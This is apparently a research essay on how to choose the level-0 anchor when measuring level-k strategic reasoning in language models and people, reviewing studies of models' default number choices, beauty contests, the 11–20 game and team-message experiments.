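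In the 11–20 game, different ways of eliciting a model's default answer can give different results. A model that reads only a request for a number from 11 to 20 has no reason to favour 20. If the experimenter keeps the game but removes the bonus, so that players receive the amount they ask for, 20 is clearly best. If she removes the payments as well, the model again has no reason to favour 20. "Payoffs removed" could therefore describe two different experiments, one without the bonus and one without any payments. With the full rules and an instruction to answer at once, the model may ask for 19, either because it has seen the game before or because it compares the payoffs without writing the comparison down.

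It is hard to prevent a model from reasoning. An instruction to reply with only a number stops it from writing out steps, but the network still does a lot of computation before it produces the first token. Two thirds of 50 is easy to calculate, and a model that answers 33 immediately may have calculated it.

Using the base model avoids the effects of instruction tuning, but the base model is a different system from the one whose level the analyst wants to measure. If the prompt reads like a game theory textbook, the base model's likely continuation may be the equilibrium.

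The picking conditions in the studies by Aharon and colleagues and by Ballestero and colleagues come closest to the second method.

### Where K-Level Reasoning starts

One well-known method for making language models reason in levels already starts from something like a default. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a beauty contest with five players, numbers from 1 to 100 and a multiplier of 0.8. At depth 1, their method gives the model the rules and any earlier rounds and asks for a choice. At depth 2, it first predicts each opponent's choice with a separate depth-1 query, then shows the model those predictions and asks it to respond. At depth 3, the predictions come from depth-2 queries.

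The scheme uses depth 1 in place of level 0. Zhang and colleagues define depth 1 as choosing without anticipating anyone else. But the depth-1 query contains the whole game, and its definition doesn't prevent the model from reasoning about its opponents. If GPT-4 answers 40 because it predicts that the others will average 50, the method still treats 40 as an answer made without anticipation. The recursion therefore starts from the third kind of default, except that the model isn't barred from reasoning.

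The averages and depths that Zhang and colleagues published fit a "strategic depth" measured from 50 rather than from the model's own default answer. The reported depth of 0.25 for GPT-4's direct answer implies that it averaged about 47.3 in the first round, so depth can be recalculated using that average as level 0.

| Method | Average first choice | Steps from 50 | Steps from the direct answer |
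|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.3 (implied) | 0.25 | 0 |
| K-Level Reasoning, depth 2 | 38.4 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| K-Level Reasoning, depth 3 | 32.8 | 1.89 | 1.64 |

Here the direct answer is the better starting point, because the method feeds such answers into the recursion. Recounting from it gives 0.93 steps at depth 2, where the model responds once, but only 1.64 steps at depth 3, where it responds twice. The score of 1.89 hides most of that shortfall from two steps.

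Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, call a model's own answer level 0. They repeatedly asked Llama 2 70B for a choice and used the frequencies of its answers as the level-0 strategy. In two of their three algorithms, higher levels respond to strategies built up from this one, while the third starts from two strategies chosen at random. But the prompt for the level-0 answer told the model to care only about maximising its gains, and it included examples of earlier play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, both players defected. A model that then defects may be copying them or working out its best choice. This ambiguity matters little for their aim of producing strategies that are harder to exploit, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to count steps of reasoning from that answer.

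### Which numbers models choose

The largest body of evidence on defaults comes from the first method. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) studied 18 families of open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect. The main prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Ansari computed the probability that the model would write each integer and then stop, rather than collecting answers. Ansari included the stop because a "1" could be the first digit of "17".

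Instruction-tuned models answered in two conditions, one with a free reply and one where the reply already began with "Answer:". Base models first saw two worked examples, so that a number would naturally come next. Usable results came from 33 tuned and 16 base conditions. The table shows the integer that most often had the highest probability as the answer.

| Range | Tuned models | Conditions sharing it | Base models | Conditions sharing it |
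|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

In the range that matters for the beauty contest, 50 is narrowly the most common favourite among base models, and 42 is the favourite in three conditions. Among tuned models, 42 is the most common favourite, and 73 is second, with six conditions.

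The tuned models seem to avoid 50 because it is round, not because it is in the middle. With an upper limit of 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 92 percent of the probability they would get in a uniform draw, while tuned models gave them almost none. To test the midpoint apart from roundness, Ansari ranked 51 against the other integers that are neither endpoints nor multiples of 5. It ranked at the 61st percentile in the median base condition and the 41st in the median tuned condition, so tuned models avoid the middle only slightly.

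Base models also come much closer than tuned models to the uniform anchor. In the 1–100 range, the median base condition would need to move about 24 percent of its probability to become uniform, compared with 84 percent for the median tuned condition. A uniform level-0 is therefore a tolerable description of how a base model picks a number, but it poorly describes the tuned models that people use.

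None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Ansari turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. Much larger models may have different default answers.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four tuned versions of each. Every version gave 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 7 even for the base models, but the tuned models gave it much more often, and Meta's own tuned version gave it most of the time. Among the tuned models, the version trained only on example answers stayed closest to a uniform distribution. The larger models were further from uniform than the smaller ones.

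In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a number 75,600 times in total, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. The most common answers overall in the 1 to 100 range were 37, 47 and 73. GPT-4o mini most often chose 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73.

Using these favourites as anchors for the beauty contest would change the estimated levels substantially. With a multiplier of 2/3, an anchor of 42 lowers every level by 0.43 compared with an anchor of 50, and an anchor of 73 raises every level by 0.93. A choice of 22 is then at level 1.6 or level 3.0, depending on which of GPT-4o mini's second-tier favourites is the anchor.

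The calculation also needs the model's average answer rather than its favourite, because a level-1 player in a large group responds to the average of the unthinking choices. The favourite may be far from that average. If a model answers 42 in 60 percent of cases and 73 in the rest, its average is 54.4. Using 42 as the anchor would lower every level by 0.43, whereas using 54.4 would raise every level by 0.21.

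In the 11–20 game, this kind of default gives results that hardly anyone would accept. Tuned models almost never pick either end of a range, which here includes 20. Ansari's ranges all started at 1, but suppose a model treats 11–20 like 1–10 and always picks 17. A level-1 player would then request 16, a level-2 player 15, and so on down to 11 at level 6. A level-7 player would request 20, so the very common request for 19 would count as eight steps of reasoning. Removing only the bonus gives a default of 20, which puts a request for 19 at level 1.

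### An answer of 44.44

Po Han Teo's June 2026 working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports an answer that no anchor can explain on its own. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family in 360 settings, combining six model sizes, five temperatures, two numerical precisions, base and instruction-tuned versions, and three task framings. In the beauty-contest prompt, Teo specified 18 players and a multiplier of 0.6667, and asked the model to think about which number gave it the best chance of winning. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 at every temperature.

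| Starting point | Level of 44.44 |
|---|---|
| 42, the commonest favourite among Ansari's tuned models | −0.14 |
| 44.44, if this is simply the model's default | 0 |
| 50 | 0.29 |
| 66.7, the highest possible target | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |

The answer 44.44 is 100 multiplied by 2/3 twice, which makes 50 an unlikely starting point. The model may have taken two steps from 100 or one step from 66.7, or it may have recalled 44.44 from an explanation of the game that rules out high numbers step by step. We can't tell which from the answer alone. Changing the multiplier to 1/2 would help a little, because two steps from 100 would then give 25, while a memorised 44.44 might not change.

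The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are another reason for caution. It answered about 0.91 when Teo ran it at four-bit precision, 44.51 at eight-bit and 39.16 at sixteen-bit. With 50 as the level-0 starting point, those answers correspond to levels 9.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Storing a model's weights less precisely surely doesn't add nine steps of reasoning, and Teo treats the four-bit answer as an artefact.

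Teo's finding that instruction-tuned models "open at a higher level" than base models doesn't show whether the two start from different numbers in the beauty contest. The finding comes from a regression over the 360 settings and concerns a different game, in which four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. "Level" there means the size of the first contribution. Each player earns the most by keeping every token, so a higher opening level means more cooperation.

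### Random numbers and unthinking players

The main weakness of the evidence on number choice is that all three studies asked for a random number. Somebody who wants to sound random avoids numbers that stand out, but a non-strategic player might choose those numbers. Ansari cites Kubovy and Psotka's psychological account, in which people look for a number that will seem spontaneous. Doing so already involves some thought about how another person will see the answer.

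Coronado-Blázquez found that in about 10 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 considers a central value in its written reasoning, usually 50 or 67 for the 1–100 range, and immediately rejects it. A number rejected for being too obvious seems a better candidate for level-0 than the model's final answer.

The same method would probably have misled researchers about people. Coronado-Blázquez mentions a YouTube channel's informal poll of 200,000 people, in which numbers such as 37 and 73 were popular and multiples of 10 were the least popular. An analyst who used those favourites as the starting point would have rejected 50. Yet Nagel's subjects clustered near 33 and 22, as expected of players who start from 50.

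A defender of the default can reply that this only counts against one way of measuring it. An experimenter can ask the model to name any number, without saying "random", or can describe the game without mentioning the prize. This is a good reply, but accepting it means setting aside most of the available data. The evidence for 42 and 73 shows which numbers models give when asked for a random one, which is only weak evidence about where they start in a game.

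### Defaults that move

A default can change with details that have nothing to do with strategy. In Ansari's data, the tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters favoured 12 in the 1–30 range when it could reply freely, and 15 when its reply already began with "Answer:". Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini 2.0, at the highest temperature, chose 7 from the 1–10 range every time in English but only 34 percent of the time in Japanese. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the frequencies became much more even, partly because the tuned models avoided repeating numbers.

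Training also changes the default answer, and the base model's preference doesn't predict how. The base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had no preference for 17 in the 1–30 range, but the tuned version chose it with a probability above 99.9 percent. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, but the tuned version, with its reply already begun, almost always chose 15.

These differences also appear in games. West and Potts had models hide from an opponent who knew how likely the model was to choose each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random hider would escape about 85 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped in 75.5 percent of rounds, and its four tuned versions escaped in 31 to 53 percent.

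The best reply is to measure the default on exactly the version of the model that plays the game, with the same language and settings and as much of the same wording as possible. The base model therefore can't stand in for the tuned one. An analyst can also try several wordings and report the range. If they give defaults between 42 and 57, the level in a beauty contest with a multiplier of 2/3 is uncertain by 0.75. A wider range would suggest that the model has no stable starting point, in which case reporting its level to two decimal places doesn't mean much.

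People's starting points also change. Arad and Rubinstein thought that 20 became more attractive when they gave it a second way of winning. That change affected the payoffs, so players had a reason to respond to it. When a model's favourite changes because its reply begins with "Answer:", the payoffs are the same and give no reason for the change.

### Famous games

Giving the model the full game and forbidding reasoning seems to come closest to the theory's level-0. In the beauty contest, though, the model may give an answer that other people have already reasoned out, since Gao and colleagues found that models could usually reproduce the game's instructions. Suppose a model answers 33 immediately and 22 when it has room to think. The second answer is level 2 if the anchor is 50, but only level 1 if the anchor is the model's own immediate answer.

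Someone who favours the default could accept this result. If the model learned 33 from its training text, the first step was already in that text and the model took only the second, so a measure of the model's own reasoning should count one step. But a model that quickly works out two thirds of 50 also answers 33 at once, and it deserves credit for two steps.

Teo's account, that models retrieve a level by recognising the kind of game, makes the difficulty worse. If it is right, a model's immediate and considered answers could be the same, which would put the model at level 0 whatever number it outputs. That might be accurate for a model that only retrieves answers from memory, but it would be a strange way to describe one that had done the calculation so often in training that it no longer needed to write it down.

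An unfamiliar game largely avoids the problem, because the model has no published answer to repeat. Using a base model leaves the problem in place, since it was trained on the same explanations and may continue the text with one of their answers.

### Comparing models with different defaults

Measuring each model from its own default also removes the common reference point that Liu and colleagues had when they assumed uniform level-0 play for all six of their models. Suppose two models both name 28 in the beauty contest, but their defaults are 42 and 73. The first would be scored at level 1.0 and the second at level 2.4, although they play identically. If the second model's developer retrained it so that its default fell to 42 but it still named 28, its level would drop by 1.4.

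If the models really did start from 42 and 73, the second had further to go to reach 28, so its step count should be higher. Measuring both from the same starting point would hide this difference.

Measurement error is a more serious difficulty. An error in a common anchor leaves the gaps between models unchanged, but errors in separate anchors don't cancel. Measuring one model's default as 42 when it is really 47 lowers that model's level by 0.28 without changing the others. Errors of this size are likely because prompt wording easily shifts a default, so a gap of a quarter of a level between two models could come entirely from the prompts used to find their defaults.

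*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* uses a level-0 opponent that plays at random in one condition and takes a stated action in the other, and it warns against comparing models' accuracy against that opponent across the two conditions. If each model's own default serves as its level-0, a similar warning applies to comparing any two models. An analyst can reduce this problem by publishing each model's choices and measured default alongside its level, so that anyone who prefers to use the same level-0 for every model can recalculate the levels.

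## Measuring the anchor from choices and stated beliefs

Measuring a model's default answer lets researchers estimate the anchor instead of assuming it. Economists have done the same with people, using either their choices alone or what they write about their reasoning. The results are hard to compare because researchers disagree about whether level-0 describes how some people actually play or only what players believe about others.

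Shapiro and colleagues report that the literature typically considers level-0 "a person's model of others rather than an actual person". On this view, an analyst measures level-0 by finding out what strategic players believe about others. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, conclude instead that more than a third of players are at level 0. An analyst who agrees can look for those players and record what they choose.

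The number of steps a higher-level player has taken depends on how that player believes level-0 players behave, not on how they actually behave, so an analyst can safely use real level-0 behaviour instead only if it matches the belief.

### Fitting level-0 to people's choices

Wright and Leyton-Brown doubted that even a non-strategic player would choose an action that always pays everyone very little as often as any other. They looked for a better rule that an analyst could apply to any table of payoffs. They started with six features of actions that might attract such a player, none of which required a belief about how others would pursue their own payoffs. They repeatedly fitted the features' weights on nine tenths of the 142 games from their earlier comparison of models, predicted choices in the rest, and kept four of the features.

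| Feature | What it favours | Favourite in the 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | the highest possible payoff | 19, which can pay 39 |
| Worst case | the highest guaranteed payoff | 20 |
| Fairness | the chance of the most equal payoffs | none |
| Symmetry | the highest payoff if both players choose the same action | 20 |

Adding the other two features, smallest regret and highest joint payoff, improved the fit to the games used for fitting but made predictions for new games worse.

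The level-0 probability of an action *a* is

$$\pi_0(a) = \frac{w_0 + \sum_f w_f f(a)}{\sum_{a'} \left[w_0 + \sum_f w_f f(a')\right]}$$

where $f(a)$ measures how strongly a feature favours the action, $w_f$ is the weight of that feature, and $w_0$ is the weight of uniform play. A feature that favours all actions equally counts as zero. Fairness received by far the largest weight of the four features and the best case the second largest, while uniform play kept nearly half of the total.

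All three models tested predicted new choices much better with this level-0 than with uniform play. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models improved the most, closing much of the gap to a stronger model that combines a cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses. Adding graded versions of the four features, which also account for how good the second-best action is, improved predictions further, but by less.

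The improvement is less relevant to the two games in which researchers most often test language models. Fairness has no effect in either, because two players who make the same choice get the same payoff, so every choice can lead to a perfectly fair outcome. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for uniform play, 0.25 for fairness, 0.15 for the best case and 0.05 for each of the others, which matches the order Wright and Leyton-Brown found. Level-0 players in the 11–20 game then ask for 19 about 12 percent of the time, for 20 about 11 percent of the time, and for each lower amount 9.5 percent of the time, and the best response is still 19.

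In a beauty contest with 18 players and a multiplier of 2/3, the features do even less to distinguish one choice from another. Any whole number from 1 to 99 can win the entire prize in some situation, and none guarantees a share of it. The fitted level-0 is therefore almost uniform and still averages 50. It couldn't have detected a preference for round numbers, because Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately left out everything about how a game is presented.

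The new four-feature level-0 changed the estimated depths. The median estimate of the level-0 share stayed at 37 percent, but about 20 percent of the population moved from above level 3 to level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that high levels in the older model had approximated a more realistic level-0. Some of the deep reasoning found with that model was probably a product of the uniform anchor.

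With the graded features added, the level-0 share rose to 65 percent. Wright and Leyton-Brown take their high estimates as strong evidence that non-strategic players exist, but a more flexible level-0 model can also fit choices that strategic players made for other reasons. Their fit also can't separate actions from beliefs, because their model uses one distribution for both what level-0 players do and what everyone else expects of them. The fitted weights are therefore a compromise between the two.

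### First impulses and hidden starting points

In 2010, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman tried to measure what people choose in the beauty contest before thinking about it. According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, the three imposed a time limit of random length, which gave subjects a reason to enter a number quickly and revise it after thinking. They assumed the early numbers were level-0 choices and found that these did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution.

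An early number may not be a level-0 choice, though. A player who knows she can change it may type any number just to have an entry, while a quick thinker may already have worked out 33. Even a first impulse shows what a player does without thinking rather than what she expects of others. If she enters 71 and later changes it to 33, she may well have reasoned from 50 rather than from 71.

Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2021), in *Uncovering seeds*, tried to recover the beliefs themselves from final choices. They call the average that a player expects from level-0 players her seed. Each player can have a different one, but Ballester and colleagues assume that seeds are distributed in the same way at every level above 0. With a multiplier of 2/3, the density of observed choices is then

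$$g(x) = p_0 f_0(x) + \sum_{k \ge 1} p_k \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^k f\!\left(\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^k x\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of players at level *k*, $f_0$ describes level-0 choices and $f$ describes the seeds. Level-1 choices have the same pattern as the seeds, squeezed into the range from 0 to 66.7. Level-2 choices have it squeezed into the range from 0 to 44.4. Their algorithm searches for the shares and patterns that make the observed choices most likely.

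They applied it to 1,146 choices that 191 people made in six beauty contests with different multipliers. The seeds had their largest peak at 100 and smaller ones at 50, 40 and 80. A start from 100 may also explain the 44.44 that Teo's largest model gave.

The method still can't separate starting points that are a whole level apart, such as 50 and 75. When both seeds and both levels are equally common, it gives odds of 3 to 2 that somebody who names 33 took two steps from 75 rather than one from 50, because the level-2 pattern covers a narrower range and is therefore denser. Ballester and colleagues point out this bias. In data from beauty contests that three newspapers ran for their readers, the algorithm put many seeds between 70 and 80 instead of producing a spike at 50, but this is poor evidence that the readers started from 75.

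The estimated share of level-0 players depends heavily on how much the analyst restricts the pattern of their choices. With no restriction, the share was between 35 and 55 percent across the newspaper contests and one other game. When Ballester and colleagues required level-0 choices to be uniform, the share in the newspaper data fell to between 15 and 20 percent. The seeds stayed in similar places, so the extra level-0 players in the unrestricted estimate were mostly people whose choices were hard to explain from the seeds.

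In the further game, each player's target depended on other players' choices and, for some players, on a fixed value of 80 given in the rules. About half of the subjects above level 0 had an estimated seed of 80. Apparently, a number in the instructions can become a starting point, so examples in prompts for language models should be chosen carefully.

This method would be of little use for a single language model, because it needs a population whose choices vary. If a model outputs 33 in nearly every run, more runs won't provide that variation.

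### What teammates tell each other

In *Out of Your Mind* (2014), Burchardi and Penczynski paired players into teams whose members shared the winnings equally. Each player wrote a suggested number and a single message to convince her teammate, before seeing anything from the teammate. They exchanged these, and each entered a final number. The computer picked one of the two final numbers at random as the team's choice. The message was a player's only chance to influence her teammate, so she had an incentive to explain her reasoning clearly.

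Two assistants who know the level-k model read each message without seeing the suggested number. They record the lowest level that fits the message and, if it contains one, a level-0 belief, which is a number about other people's play that the writer did not derive from anything else. If she writes that others will play around 60, that most people will therefore play 40, and that the team should go lower still, the level-0 belief is 60, not 40. The assistants then see the suggested number and record the highest level that fits. For example, someone who explains only that 74 is her favourite number is at level 0.

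*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, published in August 2026, replicated the experiment with 72 subjects at the University of Virginia. The table compares the results for a multiplier of 2/3.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded level-0 belief | 36 | 35 |
| Mean level-0 belief | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |
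| Players identified as level 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Mean number suggested by level-0 players | 62.4 | 49.8 |
| Mean number suggested by everyone | 43.9 | 36.6 |

Both mean beliefs are significantly above 50. Burchardi and Penczynski explained this by suggesting that the fraction 2/3 in the rules pulls beliefs upwards. If so, a multiplier of 1/3 should pull them down, but in the replication the mean belief with that multiplier was 54.3. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because individual beliefs varied widely and everybody had already played the game with 2/3.

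It is better to count each person's steps from her own stated belief, and to use a range of anchors for the half of the subjects who didn't state one, than to use the group's mean belief of 57.6 for everybody. Using the mean would raise each level by 0.35 compared with an anchor of 50, although the median belief in the replication was exactly 50. For example, a person who expects 50 and names 33 has taken one step, but measuring from the mean would give her a level of 1.4.

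The beliefs also help explain why the Virginia students suggested lower numbers than the original subjects. The students' starting points were no lower, so they probably reasoned further. Without the messages, lower starting points would have explained the difference equally well.

In both experiments, the beliefs did not differ significantly from what level-0 players suggested. However, counting from those suggestions instead of the beliefs would raise levels by 0.30 in the original and lower them by 0.36 in the replication. With only 17 and 11 level-0 players, the tests could easily have missed differences of this size.

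The small numbers also weaken the evidence about uniform play. Burchardi and Penczynski rejected the hypothesis that level-0 players choose uniformly, and the replication did not. But 11 people whose suggestions have a standard deviation of 25 are too few to establish that level-0 play is uniform, since their true average could plausibly be anywhere from the low thirties to the high sixties.

### How a choice of 19 moves from level 9 to level 1

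The replication also used the message method in Goeree and colleagues' Extreme version of the 11–20 game, where the boxes run in a row from 19 down to 11, followed by 20. A player earns the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's, so 19 is nine steps from 20. Most people again chose 19 or 20.

Of the 72 subjects, 31 were at level 0 according to their messages. Twelve of them suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest suggested various lower amounts. Of the 21 higher-level players with a recorded belief, 13 expected level-0 players always to choose 20, and on average they gave 20 a probability of 70 percent. The difference between these beliefs and the level-0 players' actual suggestions was statistically significant.

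The best response depends on two probabilities. Choosing 11 pays, on average, 11 plus 20 times the chance that the other player chooses 20. Choosing 19 pays, on average, 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player chooses 18, the next box to the right. Choosing 20 always pays 20, since no box lies to its right.

| Level-0 assumption | Payoff of 11 | Payoff of 19 | Payoff of 20 | Level-1 choice |
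|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 31 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| Average stated belief | 25 | 21.1 | 20 | 11 |
| Observed level-0 suggestions | 18.7 | over 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Uniform | 13 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Choosing 11 beats the certain 20 only if the other player chooses 20 more than 45 percent of the time, and only 39 percent of level-0 players did. Choosing 19 beats the certain 20 if the other player chooses 18 more than 5 percent of the time, which takes only two of the 31 level-0 players, so 19 is the level-1 choice. Nobody can win the bonus against an opponent who chooses 19, because no box lies to its left, so level-2 players choose 20. The two popular choices are therefore at levels 1 and 2.

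But this uses what level-0 players did, while a level-1 player responds to what she believes they will do. The best response to the average stated belief is 11, which makes 19 level 9 again. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* makes only the qualified claim that the stated beliefs point in the same direction because they put some weight on 17, 18 and 19. That is true of some individuals, since somebody who expects level-0 players to choose 18 reaches 19 in one step, but the best response for the 13 people who expected only 20 is 11.

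The messages offer a simpler explanation for many of the choices. Of the 47 people who suggested 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff and seven mentioned preventing the other team from winning the bonus, which choosing 19 does. The assistants found no message that could reflect more than two steps of reasoning, so nobody seems to have reached 19 in nine steps, whatever the right anchor is. Wright and Leyton-Brown's features, which don't depend on the order of the boxes, also favour these two amounts.

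The replication gives better support for an anchor of 20 in the original 11–20 game. The 44 people with recorded beliefs assigned 20 an average probability of 90 percent. They had already played two rearranged versions of the game, so their beliefs may partly reflect practice.

The number of level-0 players also changed with the game. Of the same 72 people, 31 were level-0 in the Extreme version but only 13 in the original, although practice may again explain part of the difference. An analyst therefore can't easily treat level-0 players as a fixed group whose behaviour can be measured once and used everywhere.

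### Whose level-0 a language model should have in mind

These experiments asked students about other students. A language model may play against students, game theorists or copies of itself, and its level-0 belief should depend on which. The beliefs above suggest an anchor between 50 and 58 against unthinking students. Against other language models, the anchor would depend on those models' default answers, which may be different.

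In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) varied the opponents they described to five models from 2024. They ran 16 versions of the beauty contest and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. The table shows the average answers in four versions with a multiplier of 2/3. In two of them, the opponents were described as having low or high scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. The numbers in brackets are levels calculated from an anchor of 50, as if each average were a single choice.

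| Model | First-year economics students | Audience of game theory conferences | Low test scores | High test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8 (1.9) | 7.4 (4.7) | 41.9 (0.4) | 6.7 (4.9) |
| GPT-4o | 23.7 (1.8) | 5.9 (5.3) | 28.9 (1.3) | 9.5 (4.1) |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.6 (2.0) | 4.1 (6.2) | 24.2 (1.8) | 14.5 (3.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.5 (3.2) | 2.7 (7.2) | 18.9 (2.4) | 2.5 (7.3) |
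| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 (0.4) | 37.8 (0.7) | 41.1 (0.5) | 38.5 (0.6) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated level ranges from 0.4 to 4.9, so a single number for its depth of reasoning would mean very little. At least three things could explain the differences between the columns. The model may have expected unthinking players to start from a different number, or expected its opponents to reason further from the same number. It may also have been role-playing, because the prompt told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. In one answer with low-scoring opponents, Claude described itself as having a low score and going with its first instinct. Claude was imitating a shallow reasoner there, so the answer doesn't show what it expected of others or how far it could reason.

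Lower answers weren't necessarily better either. The conference audiences averaged 19.0 in the human experiments that Alekseenko and colleagues replicated, so a number near 13 would have been closest to the target. Every model except Llama answered well below that. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that most of the models overestimated how sophisticated their opponents were. Counting steps makes this error look like deeper reasoning.

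People also change their choices when their opponents change. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest with a multiplier of 2/3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average, and many more students chose 0 against the models than against people.

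With an anchor of 50 for both games, the students took 1.3 steps against people and 1.9 against language models. They probably didn't become better at reasoning within one session, although practice may have helped because everyone played against people first. A change in their beliefs about their opponents could also explain the difference. They could have taken 1.3 steps both times if they expected unthinking language models to average about 40 instead of 50, or they could have kept the same starting point and expected the models to reason further than people.

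Students who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability, but also said they expected the models to cooperate. Someone who chooses 0 hoping all three players will share the prize hasn't counted down from any anchor. The students' expectations were also wrong. Given the same task, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, so any number below 50 would have beaten them.

To separate belief from depth in a language model, an experimenter could keep the description of the model fixed and vary only the opponents. She could also ask the model to predict the average of the other players' numbers. If it predicts 33 and names 22, it has responded correctly to its prediction. But a prediction about the opponents isn't the same as a level-0 belief. The model may have derived 33 from 50, which makes 22 level 2, or it may simply expect people to name 33, which makes 22 level 1. This is why Burchardi and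 Penczynski's assistants had to decide whether a number was derived.

### Reading the anchor from a model's explanation

The message method would be easy to adapt to language models. The experimenter could run two conversations, tell the model in each that it shares a prize with a teammate, and ask for a suggested number and one message to persuade that teammate. She would then give each model the other's message and ask for a final number. People, or another model, would code the messages for level-0 beliefs before seeing the suggested numbers, and leave the belief blank when a message gives none. She would repeat this many times, because the model might explain itself differently in different conversations.

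The incentive to explain well may not carry over to language models, because they stand to lose only hypothetical points, whereas a person can lose money. If the teammate is a copy of the same model, it may already tend to choose the same number, leaving little need for persuasion. A different model would be a better teammate, and the prompt would have to make clear whether the opponents are people or models.

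Coding the messages would also be harder than it looks. Alekseenko and colleagues asked for an explanation with every answer, and their examples show several ways a stated starting point can mislead.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet once listed levels 0 to 3 as 50, 33, 22 and 15, mentioned what studies had found, and chose 14. A research assistant would record a level-0 belief of 50 and about three steps of reasoning. But Claude was reciting the published model, and it might have written the same list whatever it expected of its opponents. A student who had taken game theory could do the same. However, few participants in these experiments had taken it, while most language models were trained on text about the game.

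GPT-4o mini started from an average of 50 and worked out a target of 33.33. It then reasoned that it should go lower because its opponents would tend towards higher numbers, and it chose 25. This conclusion doesn't follow, because higher choices by opponents would raise the target. An analyst could still count 1.7 steps from 50 to 25, at two-thirds per step, even though the model didn't reach 25 by that reasoning.

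Gemini 1.5 Flash mentioned 66 as the natural first choice, then 50, then 40, and finally chose 0. Its starting point could be 66, 50, or even 100, since it calculated 66 as two thirds of 100. It also miscalculated two thirds of 66 as 66. Identifying the right anchor wouldn't help, because no anchor gives a choice of 0 a finite level.

Even a consistent explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its number. The model may have been likely to answer 33 before it wrote anything, and then produced the usual argument for 33. Human explanations can have the same problem, since people can justify a choice after making it and the team messages are attempts to persuade. But with a language model, an experimenter can run a test that would be impossible with a person: stop the explanation after the starting number, change 50 to 60, and let the model continue. If the model uses the new number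 and takes one step, its answer should rise from 33 to 40. If the answer stays at 33, it probably didn't come from the 50 in the original explanation.

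## Stating the anchor in the prompt, and games that depend on it less

An experimenter can tell a model how unthinking (level-0) opponents play, instead of guessing what it believes about them, or choose games in which that belief matters less. Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar took the first approach in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (August 2026). They described a level-0 opponent to four language models and checked whether the models could work out the higher levels of play from that description.

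### Choosing what to state

Zhang and Sarkar used one rule to set level-0 in four games with quite different payoffs. Under this rule, level-0 is the choice that would have the highest payoff if every bonus were granted whatever the opponent did, because a non-strategic player doesn't consider whether she will meet the conditions for a bonus.

In their modified 11–20 game, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for choosing exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for choosing exactly 1 less. If a player is granted both bonuses, choosing *s* earns *s* + 32 points, so level-0 chooses 70. In their all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids whether they win or not. The higher bidder wins 12, and each player gets 6 if they tie. If a player is granted both prizes, bidding *s* earns 18 − *s*, so level-0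 bids 0. A player can't win both bonuses or both prizes at once, but adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change which choice is best.

The rule is still only one of several options, and a game that measures depth of reasoning under one rule may not measure it under another. In their Nash demand game, two players each demand from 1 to 20 points of a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. Under the rule that grants every payment, level 0 demands 20, and the next levels demand 19, 18 and so on. Under the rule of taking the largest sure payment, level 0 demands 10, which guarantees at least 8 points. The best response to 10 is 10, so every level would make the same demand.

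In the beauty contest, granting the prize makes every number equally good, so the rule can't supply an anchor there.

### Levels that never share a choice

An experimenter who states the anchor also needs a game in which players at different levels make different choices. Zhang and Sarkar call a game distinguishable up to depth *K* if no two levels from 0 to *K* lead to the same choice.

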